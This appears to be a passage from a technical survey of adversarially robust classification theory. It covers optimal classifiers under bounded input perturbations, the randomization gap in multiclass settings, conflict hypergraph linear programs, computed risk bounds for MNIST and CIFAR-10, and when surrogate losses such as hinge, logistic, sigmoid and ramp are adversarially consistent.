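An adversary who announces an unsplit attack in advance can therefore cause an error rate of at most 1/4. With the even split, each of the points −1 and 1 has a quarter of all the data with one label and a quarter with the other, so every classifier errs half the time. The split attack and the constant classifier +1 form an equilibrium with value 1/2. If the adversary could not randomize, there would be a duality gap of 1/4, although the defender would not gain from randomizing.

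The example gives the same error rates for any budget of at least 1 and less than 2, with suitable changes to the destinations, so the distances need not be exactly $2\varepsilon$. At a budget of 2, the adversary can move all the data to 0 and no longer needs to split any of it.

### How many optimal classifiers there are

Optimal classifiers are rarely unique. If the +1 data are at 2, the −1 data are at −2, and the adversary can move each point by at most 1, then no data can reach the region strictly between −1 and 1. The labels a classifier assigns there don't affect its robustness.

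In the three-point example, by contrast, optimal classifiers cannot be combined freely. The constant classifiers +1 and −1 both reach the lowest risk of 1/2, but the classifier $h_1$, which agrees with one or the other at each input, has adversarial risk 1.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) calls two optimal regions equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains their intersection and lies inside their union is also optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent. This holds in the example with data at −2 and 2, but not in the three-point example. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relates this uniqueness to whether minimizing a convex surrogate loss in training also minimizes the adversarial risk.

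The optimal region need not be unique, but the union and intersection of any two optimal regions are also optimal, by submodularity. Bungert and colleagues use this to show that there is a largest and a smallest optimal region, up to null sets of the reference measure. In the three-point example, these are the whole line and the empty set.

In a zero-sum game, every optimal classifier is a best response to every optimal attack. So wherever one label is strictly more common after an optimal attack, all optimal classifiers must give that label, except on a null set of the attacked data. They can differ only where the attack leaves the labels equally common or leaves no data.

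In the example with two normal distributions, the means after the optimal attack are 0.5 and −0.5, and the labels are equally common only at 0. The boundary at 0 is therefore the only optimal one, up to a set of zero volume. The same argument applies to the linear classifier that Kumano gives for normal distributions in several dimensions.

On a line, one can often find the candidates by calculus. Suppose the densities $p_+$ and $p_-$, now weighted by how common each label is, are continuous, and $A$ consists of intervals that are longer than $2\varepsilon$ and more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the left end $a$ of an interval moves slightly to the right, the classifier becomes vulnerable on +1 inputs near $a+\varepsilon$ and safe on −1 inputs near $a-\varepsilon$. At an optimum these effects must balance:

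$$p_+(a+\varepsilon)=p_-(a-\varepsilon).$$

At a right end $b$, the condition is $p_+(b-\varepsilon)=p_-(b+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0$, both say that the boundary lies where the labels are equally common.

For example, let the normal distributions have means 1 and −1, and let 60% of the data have label +1. The condition gives

$$a=-\frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The boundary is at −0.20 without an adversary, at −0.41 with a budget of 0.5 and at −2.03 with a budget of 0.9. The defender misclassifies more of the rarer class as the budget grows. At a budget of 1, the adversary can make the two distributions coincide, so the constant classifier +1 is optimal.

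### Smooth boundaries

Some details of a classifier's decision regions are too small to help against an adversary. A +1 input is safe only if the whole ball around it lies in $A$. Parts of $A$ that lie in no such ball don't make any +1 input safe, and they may make nearby −1 inputs easier to attack. Relabeling these parts −1, an operation called an opening, therefore never raises the risk. The closing relabels the corresponding parts of the −1 region +1, and it never raises the risk either.

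For example, the classifier with relabeled strips from the penalized game outputs +1 between −0.5 and 0 and above 0.5. Its adversarial risk is 0.500 when the budget is 0.5. The strip from −0.5 to 0 is only half as wide as a ball of allowed perturbations. Removing it leaves a single boundary at 0.5 and lowers the risk to 0.329.

Starting from an optimal region, Awasthi and colleagues obtain an optimal classifier whose +1 region is a union of balls of radius $\varepsilon$, and another whose −1 region is. One classifier cannot always have both properties. Bungert and colleagues consider four points at the corners of a square with side $2\varepsilon$, where diagonally opposite corners have the same label and the adversary can move inputs by less than $\varepsilon$. A classifier achieves the lowest risk, 0, only if it assigns each corner's label to the whole open ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around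 that corner. These balls leave only a small gap in the center of the square. No boundary through this gap has room on both sides, at every point, for a ball of radius greater than $(\sqrt2-1)\varepsilon\approx0.41\varepsilon$.

Bungert and colleagues proved that every region between the opening and the closing of an optimal region is optimal, so an optimal region can be chosen with a smoother boundary. In Euclidean space, some optimal classifier has a boundary that is locally the graph of a differentiable function, whose slope differs between two points by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance between them. They do not claim that the exponent 1/3 is the best possible.

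The result holds for any data distribution, even if the ordinary Bayes classifier has a very irregular boundary. But it guarantees only that at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary. In the square example, a defender could label the gap in any jagged pattern without raising the risk. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect training to find a smooth boundary, but a defender who considers only smooth boundaries can still achieve the minimum risk.

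### Small budgets

When the budget is small, the perimeter term that Bungert and colleagues add to the ordinary risk roughly penalizes the length of the boundary. On a line with continuous densities, each boundary point $a$ adds about $\varepsilon\,(p_+(a)+p_-(a))$. This penalty selects among classifiers that are equally good without an adversary. Suppose the two labels are equally common between 0 and 1, with −1 more common to the left and +1 more common to the right. Without an adversary, any labeling between 0 and 1 is optimal, even one that switches hundreds of times. With a small budget, the defender wants a single boundary point, placed where the data in that interval are sparsest.

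*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves a general convergence result under conditions on the densities and on the ordinary Bayes classifier. As the adversarial budget shrinks to zero, a subsequence of optimal robust classifiers converges to a Bayes classifier with the smallest boundary, where boundary in dense regions counts for more.

That theorem measures convergence by volume, so it would allow an optimal robust classifier to have tiny areas with the wrong label far from the main boundary. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, rule this out by proving convergence in Hausdorff distance, which requires every point of each region to be close to the other region. Their result holds when the Bayes classifier is unique and the densities meet certain conditions.

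Their result also applies to a weaker adversary, who succeeds at an input only if a random perturbation changes the label with probability above a set threshold. Morris and Murray note that nobody had previously proved that an optimal classifier exists for this problem.

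## Why randomization can be needed with three or more classes

With two classes, free attacks and no restriction on the classifier, randomization is unnecessary by the threshold theorem. With three classes, a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one with only three data points, even if the defender may use any classifier.

### Three points at the corners of a triangle

Suppose three equally common classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, one per corner, and the adversary's budget is 1.1. The adversary can move any two classes to the midpoint between them, which is 1 away from both. It cannot bring all three together, because even the center of the triangle is $2/\sqrt3\approx1.155$ away from each corner.

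A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two classes that can reach that midpoint. It can therefore classify at most one of the three classes correctly under attack, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3, which a constant classifier achieves.

The best randomized classifier works as follows:

- At a point that two classes can reach, it gives each of their labels probability 1/2.
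- At a point that only one class can reach, it gives that class's label.

The randomized classifier picks the correct label with probability at least 1/2 wherever the adversary moves an input, so its risk is at most 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the adversary can send half of each class to each of its two midpoints. Each midpoint then has two equally common labels, so every classifier errs at least half the time. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium with value 1/2.

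Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, define the randomization gap as the lowest adversarial risk of any deterministic classifier minus the lowest of any randomized classifier. In the triangle it is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, but only for a narrow range of budgets:

| Budget | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk | Gap |
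|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 1.155 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1.155 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

With the largest budgets, the adversary can move everything to the center, where the defender can only guess among three labels.

The gap also depends on how common the classes are. If the most common class makes up a share $p$ of the data, a deterministic classifier can correctly classify a share $p$ of the data under attack, and a randomized one can correctly classify the larger of $p$ and 1/2. The gap is 0.05 when the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%, and zero when they are 60%, 25% and 15%. In the second case, the adversary pairs all the data of the two rarer classes with data of the common class, so always answering with the common label is optimal.

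*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) and *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* independently present this example. The second paper also proves that no deterministic classifier is part of an equilibrium here. Its proof assumes that the defender could relabel the attacked points and classify everything correctly, which is false if the attack sends two classes to the same point. The conclusion still holds, because a classifier in an equilibrium must have a risk of 1/2 and every deterministic classifier has a risk of at least 2/3.

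### Why thresholding fails

With two classes, a randomized classifier is a single number at each input, and comparing that number with a level $\alpha$ gives a deterministic cut. There is a natural extension to three labels. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three consecutive pieces whose lengths are the probabilities of labels 1, 2 and 3, and answer with the label whose piece contains $\alpha$. Drawing $\alpha$ at random reproduces the randomized classifier. In the triangle this gives two cuts:

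| Level | Between 1 and 2 | Between 1 and 3 | Between 2 and 3 | Class that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<1/2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $\alpha>1/2$ | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each cut has risk 2/3, but their even mixture has risk 1/2. The difference comes entirely from class 2. The adversary fools the first cut by moving class 2 toward class 1 and the second by moving it toward class 3, but must choose a direction without knowing $\alpha$. The matching penny gap is 1/2 for class 2 and zero for the other classes, so the expected gap is 1/6. This could not happen with two classes, because a single direction of attack was best against all the cuts.

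### The conflict hypergraph

For finitely many labeled points $(x_i,y_i)$ with weights $\omega_i$, Dai and colleagues reduce the problem to one on a conflict hypergraph. A hypergraph generalizes a graph by allowing its edges, called hyperedges, to join more than two points. Here, a set of data points is a hyperedge if their labels all differ and the adversary can move them all to the same point. Single points also count as hyperedges. The conflict graph keeps only the pairs, joining two points with different labels if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

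Given a classifier, let $q_i$ be the lowest probability it assigns to the correct label $y_i$ anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$. Its accuracy under attack is then $\sum_i\omega_iq_i$. If the points of a hyperedge $e$ can all reach $x'$, the probabilities the classifier assigns to their labels at $x'$ sum to at most 1, so $\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1$.

These constraints are also sufficient. Take any nonnegative numbers $q_i$ that satisfy them. At each point $x'$, give every label the largest $q_i$ among the data points with that label that can reach $x'$. The data points that supply these values can all reach $x'$, so they form a hyperedge and the values add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to any label. The lowest randomized risk $R^*$ therefore satisfies

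$$1-R^*=\max_{q\ge0}\Big\{\sum_i\omega_iq_i:\ \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e\Big\}.$$

This is a linear program, which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identify as a fractional set packing problem. For a deterministic classifier, every $q_i$ is 0 or 1, and the same argument gives the ordinary set packing problem, which is to choose the heaviest collection of data points with at most one point from each hyperedge. The randomization gap is the difference between the two maxima.

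Only pairs matter for a deterministic classifier, because a set of points with no conflicting pair contains at most one point from each larger hyperedge. Larger hyperedges can further constrain a randomized classifier. In the triangle, the three pairs allow $q_1=q_2=q_3=1/2$. If the adversary can also reach the center, the constraint $q_1+q_2+q_3\le1$ lowers the accuracy from 1/2 to 1/3.

The dual linear program gives the adversary's strategy:

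$$\min_{z\ge0}\Big\{\sum_e z_e:\ \sum_{e\ni i}z_e\ge\omega_i\ \text{ for every point } i\Big\}.$$

The adversary moves a weight of up to $z_e$ from each member of $e$ to their common point. Because the members have different labels, the defender can correctly classify a weight of at most $z_e$ there. In the triangle, $z_e=1/6$ for each pair, which again gives an accuracy of 1/2.

### Five points in a ring

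Another example has five equally common classes at the corners of a regular pentagon with side 2, again with a budget of 1.1. Neighboring corners conflict, but the other pairs are 3.24 apart, too far for the adversary to bring together.

A deterministic classifier can protect two corners that are not neighbors, but any three corners include a neighboring pair, so its best accuracy under attack is 2/5. A randomized classifier can set every $q_i$ to 1/2 by dividing the probability evenly wherever two neighbors overlap. The adversary can limit accuracy to 1/2 by sending half of each class to each of its two adjacent midpoints, which corresponds to $z_e=1/10$ for each of the five sides. The randomization gap is therefore 1/2 − 2/5 = 1/10.

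The example also works with three classes, since labeling the points 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 around the ring produces the same conflicts. Unlike the triangle, it doesn't depend on three points that all conflict with one another.

For a ring of $n$ equally common points in which only neighbors conflict, the gap is $1/(2n)$ if $n$ is odd. The triangle is the case $n=3$, provided that the center is out of reach. If $n$ is even, the gap is zero because a deterministic classifier can protect every other point, which is half of the data.

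With two classes, conflicting neighbors always have opposite labels, so labels alternate around each ring and every ring is even. The graph is therefore bipartite, and for bipartite graphs this linear program always has an optimal solution in which every $q_i$ is 0 or 1. Randomization therefore does not help, which agrees with the threshold theorem.

### Which conflicts make randomization useful

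Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that only three kinds of structure can produce a gap:

- An uncovered clique is a set of points that conflict in pairs but that the adversary cannot all bring to one point.
- An odd hole is a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of points in which only neighbors conflict.
- An odd anti-hole is a ring of the same possible sizes in which each point conflicts with all the others except its neighbors.

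If the data points contain at least one of these structures, the gap is positive for some choice of weights. Otherwise, the gap is zero for all weights.

The proof inserts a third linear program between the two packing problems. It has one constraint for every clique, whether or not the adversary can bring its members together:

| Example | Randomized accuracy | One constraint per clique | Deterministic accuracy |
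|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Five-point ring | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

The first two columns agree for all weights exactly when there is no uncovered clique. The last two agree for all weights exactly when the conflict graph is perfect or, equivalently, when it has no odd holes or odd anti-holes. The gap is the sum of the differences between these two pairs of columns, and neither difference can be negative.

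For data with given weights, these structures are necessary but not sufficient for a gap. For example, the triangle with 60% of the data in one class contains an uncovered clique but has no gap.

### When the budget limits each coordinate

Many experiments on images limit the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. The set of allowed perturbations is then a box, and uncovered cliques cannot occur. In each coordinate, the values that a data point can reach form an interval. If every two of these intervals overlap, the largest left end is no greater than the smallest right end, so some value lies in all of them. Choosing such a value for each coordinate gives a point that the whole clique can reach.

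Odd holes are still possible. With a budget of 1, the points (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 2) form a five-point ring. Neighbors in the ring differ by at most 2 in each coordinate, and all other pairs differ by at least 3 in at least one coordinate. The gap is again 1/10.

Odd anti-holes are possible too. A five-point anti-hole is a five-point ring in a different order, so the smallest new case has seven points. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct one in seven dimensions. With equal weights, a deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the seven points, while a randomized one can give each correct label probability 1/3. The gap is 1/3 − 2/7 = 1/21.

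### How large the gap can be

The triangle example extends to any number of classes $K$ by placing one class on each of $K$ perpendicular axes, at distance 1 from the origin. Every two classes are then about 1.41 apart. With a Euclidean budget of 0.75, the adversary can bring any two classes together but not three, which would take about 0.82. A deterministic classifier protects one class, while a randomized one gives each correct label probability 1/2, so the gap between them is $1/2-1/K$. With ten classes, the gap is 0.4. It falls to 0.23 at a budget of 0.82 and disappears at 0.95, because the adversary can then bring all ten classes together.

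This construction has only one data point per class, and it doesn't work for the $\ell_\infty$ norm because it relies on an uncovered clique. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore give another construction, based on a graph construction from 1993. It starts from a graph without triangles, such as the five-point ring, and links six copies of it without creating any triangles. Each step multiplies the number of points by 6 but the size of the largest collection without conflicts by at most 4. After $t$ steps from the five-point ring, a deterministic classifier has accuracy at most $0.4\,(2/3)^t$, while a randomized classifier can still reach 1/2.

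Data with these conflicts can be constructed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm with one coordinate per data point. In coordinate $j$, point $j$ has the value 0, points that should conflict with it have the value $1.8\varepsilon$, and all others have $2.2\varepsilon$. Any graph is therefore the conflict graph of some data set if the dimension is high enough, and a similar construction works for Euclidean distance. Four steps from the five-point ring give a gap of at least 0.42, but the data set then has 6,480 points in 6,480 dimensions. The construction shows that such gaps are possible but gives no reason to expect them in practice.

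The gap cannot reach 1/2. Dropping the hyperedges with more than two points can only raise the randomized accuracy. The linear program then has an optimal solution in which every $q_i$ is 0, 1/2 or 1, a standard fact about packing in graphs. The points with $q_i=1$ do not conflict with one another, so a deterministic classifier can protect all of them. Randomization adds at most half the weight of the points with $q_i=1/2$. This is less than 1/2 unless those points make up all of the data, and in that case a deterministic classifier can still protect at least one of them.

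### How hard the gap is to compute

With three or more classes, optimizing over all randomized classifiers is easier than optimizing over only the deterministic ones. Once the hyperedges are known, the best randomized classifier can be found efficiently by solving a linear program. Finding the best deterministic classifier requires finding the heaviest set of points without conflicts, which is NP-hard in general.

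Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that deciding whether the gap is at least a given $\alpha$ is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer can be checked quickly given a set of points without conflicts whose total weight is large enough to keep the gap below $\alpha$. Unless P = NP, no algorithm decides every case in polynomial time.

They also conjecture that, unless P = NP, no necessary and sufficient condition for a positive gap can be checked in polynomial time. The theorem supports this conjecture but does not prove it, because the theorem's question includes $\alpha$, while the conjecture concerns only whether the gap is above zero. A defender can still check for the three structures in polynomial time, and so can sometimes rule out a gap quickly.

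### Data that are not at finitely many points

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* extends the adversary's linear program to any data distribution. Let $\mu_k$ be the part of the data with label $k$, and let the adversary move it to $\tilde\mu_k$. The best reply is to answer with the most common label at each place, and its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that is at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_k$. The adversary therefore looks for

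$$\min\big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ \lambda\ge\tilde\mu_k\ \text{ for every label } k\big\},$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the input space and each $\tilde\mu_k$ has to be reachable from $\mu_k$. In the triangle, the best $\lambda$ has mass 1/6 at each midpoint and a total mass of 1/2.

Splitting $\lambda$ according to which classes are present at each location turns this into a matching problem. The adversary divides the data into groups, each with at most one point from each class, so that it can move all the points in a group to a common location. It chooses the groups to minimize their total mass. This is multimarginal optimal transport, which couples $K$ distributions at once and reduces to the earlier transport formula when there are two classes. It is also the covering problem for hyperedges, with measures in place of weights.

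As with finite data, the dual problem gives an optimal classifier by assigning each label the highest value among the data points of that class within reach. The first published version of this formula could produce negative probabilities. The corrected version sets them to zero but relies on the resulting classifier being measurable, which is guaranteed for finite data but not in general. The existence theorem of García Trillos and colleagues guarantees a measurable optimal classifier when the adversary is limited to open or to closed balls. For closed balls, the existence of an optimal classifier that is measurable in the usual (Borel) sense was new even with two classes.

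In both papers the optimal classifiers are probabilistic, and with three or more classes the theorem does not ensure that a deterministic optimum exists. The triangle example shows that no theorem could ensure this in general. García Trillos and colleagues mention that taking the most likely label gives a deterministic classifier in practice. In the triangle, this loses the probabilistic classifier's guarantee on risk, because the two labels at each midpoint are tied. If ties go to 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, each class is misclassified at one of its midpoints and the risk is 1, worse than that of a constant classifier.

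### Bounds for image data

Dai and colleagues applied their linear program to MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a budget on the Euclidean distance. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST, the lowest possible adversarial risk is:

| Images | Budget 2 | Budget 2.5 | Budget 3 | Budget 3.5 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.0045 | 0.0260 | 0.1098 | 0.2587 | not computed |
| First 1,000 training images of each digit | 0.0020 | 0.0193 | 0.0877 | 0.2283 | 0.4083 |
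| Test set | 0.0025 | 0.0149 | 0.0773 | 0.2181 | 0.3987 |

With all ten classes, the exact program can have hyperedges of up to ten points and was too large to solve. Dai and colleagues instead computed lower bounds that ignore hyperedges above a certain size. The bound from pairs alone is the exact value of an easier game, in which the classifier also receives two candidate labels, one of them correct. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the bound from pairs took about three minutes to compute, and the bound that also includes triples took almost three hours. The computation that added sets of four did not finish within a day.

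On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, including the larger hyperedges (about 3 million triples and 10 million sets of four) did not change the bound. In three-class problems, triples made a difference only once the risk exceeded about 0.4.

Dai and colleagues used a random selection to bound the risk of deterministic classifiers from above. They drew data points at random, one after another, and kept each point that came up before every point it conflicts with. No two kept points conflict, so some deterministic classifier protects all of them, and their expected weight has a simple formula. At small budgets, this upper bound is close to the lower bound for randomized classifiers. The randomization gap lies between zero and the difference of the two bounds, so it must also be small. The upper bound rises sharply from a budget of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10, and beyond that the bounds no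 longer show how large the gap is.

### Do such conflicts occur at usual budgets?

Two images can conflict only if they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, which is at most 1.6 for the usual Euclidean budgets of 0.4 to 0.8. Dai and colleagues report that the average Euclidean distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 to 10.9, depending on the class. They also give the lowest possible risk on CIFAR-10 as 0 at a budget of 2, so images with different labels are essentially never within 4 of each other, even though the averages alone could hide a few close pairs.

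This also covers the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, because two images that conflict under it differ by at most 0.062 in each of 3,072 pixel values and so are at most 3.4 apart in Euclidean distance. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the best deterministic classifier therefore already has practically no adversarial risk at the usual budgets, so randomization can barely reduce it.

MNIST comes closer to having conflicts. The average distance to another class is 4.3 for ones and 7.1 for zeros, so a budget a little above 2 puts many ones in conflict with another digit. The conflicts are unevenly spread, and at a budget of 3 the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have much higher risks than all others. A triangle, however, needs three classes that are all close to one another.

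Dai and colleagues tested larger budgets on synthetic data, drawing three classes from normal distributions in the plane with means 3 away from the origin. If the means are equally spaced, an adversary needs a budget of 2.6 to make any two of them meet and 3 to make all three meet. With a variance of 0.05, the better of two simple deterministic classifiers matched the optimum up to a budget of about 2.5 and fell short above that. This is consistent with the triangle example, although another deterministic classifier might have done better than those two.

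As with two classes, these results cover only a finite data set, so the randomization gap of the underlying distribution is unknown. But they do rule out conflicts between the training images as the explanation for the high risks of trained networks. In a three-class CIFAR-10 problem, an adversarially trained network had a risk of about 0.6 at a budget where the optimum is close to 0. The best certified CIFAR-10 models that Dai and colleagues cite have risks of 0.6 at a budget of 1 and 0.8 at a budget of 2, where the optimum is again 0. The cause of these risks must lie in the networks, in their training or, for errors on new images, in generalization. Mixing several such networks may still help, but only by making up for their individual weaknesses.

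## Training losses that miss the adversarial optimum

Trained networks may fall so far short of the lowest possible adversarial risk partly because of the loss that training minimizes. A two-class network outputs a score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign. The 0-1 loss changes only when the sign does, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Training therefore minimizes a surrogate loss $\phi(yf(x))$, which falls as the score moves toward the correct side. Two common choices, both convex, are the hinge loss, $\phi(t)=\max(0,1-t)$, and the logistic loss, $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. When there is no adversary, driving either loss to its minimum over all measurable functions also minimizes the error rate, but no convex loss has the corresponding property for adversarial risk on every data distribution.

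### Calibration and consistency

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of functions whose surrogate risk tends to its lowest possible value also has an error rate that tends to its lowest possible value. This is a condition on risks, which are averages over all the data. Calibration is the corresponding condition at a single input. If label +1 has probability $\eta$ at $x$, a score of $a$ has the conditional surrogate risk

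$$C(a)=\eta\,\phi(a)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-a).$$

The loss is calibrated if, for every $\eta$, minimizing $C(a)$ also minimizes the probability of an error at $x$.

For the hinge loss with $\eta=0.7$, $C(a)=1-0.4a$ between −1 and 1, and its minimum is 0.6 at $a=1$. Any negative score makes $C$ greater than 1, so a score that nearly minimizes $C$ must have the right sign. With $\eta=1/2$, $C(a)=1$ for every score from −1 to 1. This does no harm without an adversary, because either label is wrong half the time.

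*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) cites classic results that calibration and consistency are equivalent for continuous losses of this form when the learner may use any measurable function, and so can choose the best score at each input separately. A convex loss that is differentiable at 0 has both properties exactly when its slope there is negative, as it is for the hinge and logistic losses.

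Adversarial training minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk,

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(yf(x')\big)\Big].$$

A loss is adversarially consistent if driving its expected worst-case value under attack to its minimum also drives the adversarial risk to its minimum. The learner can no longer choose the scores one input at a time, as with the 0-1 loss under attack.

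### A counterexample with one data point

Suppose all the data are at a single point $z$, the two labels are equally likely, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is positive. A constant classifier has adversarial risk 1/2, and no classifier does better. Now let

$$f_n(x)=\begin{cases}-1/n & \text{if } x=z,\\ \phantom{-}1/n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The adversary leaves the +1 inputs at $z$ and moves the −1 inputs to any other point within reach. Every prediction is then wrong, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every $n$. For both classes, the score is on the wrong side of zero by only $1/n$, so the adversarial hinge risk is $1+1/n$.

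The lowest possible adversarial hinge risk is 1, because any score at $z$ has an average hinge loss of at least 1 even without an attack, and the function that is 0 everywhere has a risk of exactly 1 under attack. The surrogate risk of $f_n$ therefore tends to its optimum, while its adversarial risk stays at twice the lowest attainable value.

More generally, if the scores within reach of $z$ range from $m$ to $M$, both between −1 and 1, the adversarial hinge risk is

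$$\tfrac12(1-m)+\tfrac12(1+M)=1+\tfrac12(M-m).$$

The hinge risk depends on how much the score varies, so a tiny variation around zero barely increases it. But that variation makes every prediction vulnerable, because the adversarial risk depends on whether the score changes sign. An exact minimizer has the same score throughout the ball, so its adversarial risk is 1/2, but training generally only approaches a minimum.

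The same functions are a counterexample for every convex loss. Convexity gives $\tfrac12\phi(a)+\tfrac12\phi(-a)\ge\phi(0)$, so the lowest possible risk is $\phi(0)$, and the adversarial surrogate risk of $f_n$ is $\phi(-1/n)$, which tends to $\phi(0)$. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a version in which both classes are uniform on a ball, so the failure does not require a point mass.

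An ordinary threshold classifier can also come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk and still have adversarial risk 1, even though a constant classifier has adversarial risk 1/2. In the three-point example, suppose $h_1$ has a score of $1/n$ to the left of −1/2 and $-1/n$ elsewhere. The adversary can move every input to a point where the score has the wrong sign and magnitude $1/n$, so the adversarial hinge risk is again $1+1/n$. The optimum is 1, because the adversary can also move all the data to 0, where the labels are equally common.

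In both examples, the classifier fails at the last step, when it reduces a score near zero to its sign. Suppose the defender instead uses the logistic probability, drawing label +1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-f_n(x)})$. The worst-case error probability is then $1/(1+e^{-1/n})$, which tends to 1/2. By the threshold theorem, thresholding this randomized classifier at some level gives a deterministic classifier that is at least as good. In the one-point example, any score threshold above $1/n$ works, because it makes the classifier constant. Drawing the label at random does not always help, however. If one label has probability 0.6 at an input and no attack is possible, a draw from the optimal logistic probabilities is wrong 48% of the time, while the sign is wrong 40% of the time.

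### How a ramp loss avoids the problem

For a width $\rho>0$, the ramp loss is

$$\phi_\rho(t)=\min\big(1,\max(0,1-t/\rho)\big).$$

The ramp loss equals 1 for every wrong score, however small, and falls to 0 when the score is correct by at least $\rho$. The functions $f_n$ have an adversarial ramp risk of 1, while a constant score of $\rho$ has a risk of 1/2, so the functions $f_n$ no longer come close to the minimum.

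Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the same loss works for every two-class distribution. The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the adversarial ramp risk of any function is at least its adversarial risk. The two risks also have the same lowest value, because any classifier can use the scores $\rho$ and $-\rho$, for which the two losses are equal. Subtracting this common lowest value from both sides gives

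$$R_\varepsilon(f)-\inf_g R_\varepsilon(g)\;\le\;R_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}(f)-\inf_g R_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}(g),$$

where $R_{\phi_\rho,\varepsilon}$ is the adversarial ramp risk. A function within 0.01 of the lowest ramp risk is therefore within 0.01 of the lowest adversarial risk.

A loss can be bounded and non-convex and still fail. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^t)$ satisfies $\phi(t)+\phi(-t)=1$, so every score costs the same when the labels are equally likely. Shifting it to the right makes indecision more expensive than a firm choice of either label:

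| Loss | Average cost of score 0 | Lowest average cost of any score |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid shifted right by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Ramp $\phi_\rho$ | 1 | 0.5 |

The adversarial surrogate risk of $f_n$ tends to the first of these numbers, so the counterexample fails when the second is lower. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the same comparison determines adversarial consistency in general.

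Losses with this guarantee are harder to optimize. The ramp loss is flat for every wrong score, so an input that the adversary can push across the boundary contributes no gradient. The shifted sigmoid's gradient is never zero, but it is tiny for scores that are badly wrong.

### Calibration for linear classifiers

Real learners choose from a limited set of functions, so several papers study calibration within such a set. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) considers linear functions $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|=1$, no constant term and inputs in the unit ball. The worst attack lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon$, so a prediction is safe only if $y\,w\cdot x$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A calibrated loss must therefore have a higher average at every score between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ than at the best score outside this range.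 When the two labels are equally likely, the average of a convex loss is lowest at 0, which is inside the range, so no convex loss is calibrated.

For bounded, decreasing losses that satisfy a condition on their shape, Bao and colleagues proved that calibration holds exactly when

$$\phi(\varepsilon)+\phi(-\varepsilon)>\phi(a)+\phi(-a)\qquad\text{for } \varepsilon<a\le1.$$

A sigmoid shifted to the right by any amount qualifies. A ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 between −1 and 1 qualifies if it is shifted to the right by an amount between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

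They also found that convex losses can be calibrated if the label probabilities are never close to 1/2. The hinge loss needs only some fixed margin between the two probabilities. The logistic loss needs a margin above $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, because the score that minimizes it, $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, must exceed $\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the probability of the more likely label. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any $\eta$ above 0.525 is enough.

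Bao and colleagues' experiments give little support to calibration as a guide to practice. They trained linear classifiers to separate MNIST zeros from each of the other nine digits, with a budget of 0.1 and losses shifted by 0.5. The average adversarial risks were 10% for the ramp loss, 11% for the hinge loss, 13% for the sigmoid loss and 29% for the logistic loss. They emphasize the ramp loss's strong result, but their theorem requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1. The sigmoid loss is calibrated, yet it did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs.

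### Calibration without consistency

Bao and colleagues stated in the first published version of their paper that calibration implies consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) disproved this, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrected version.

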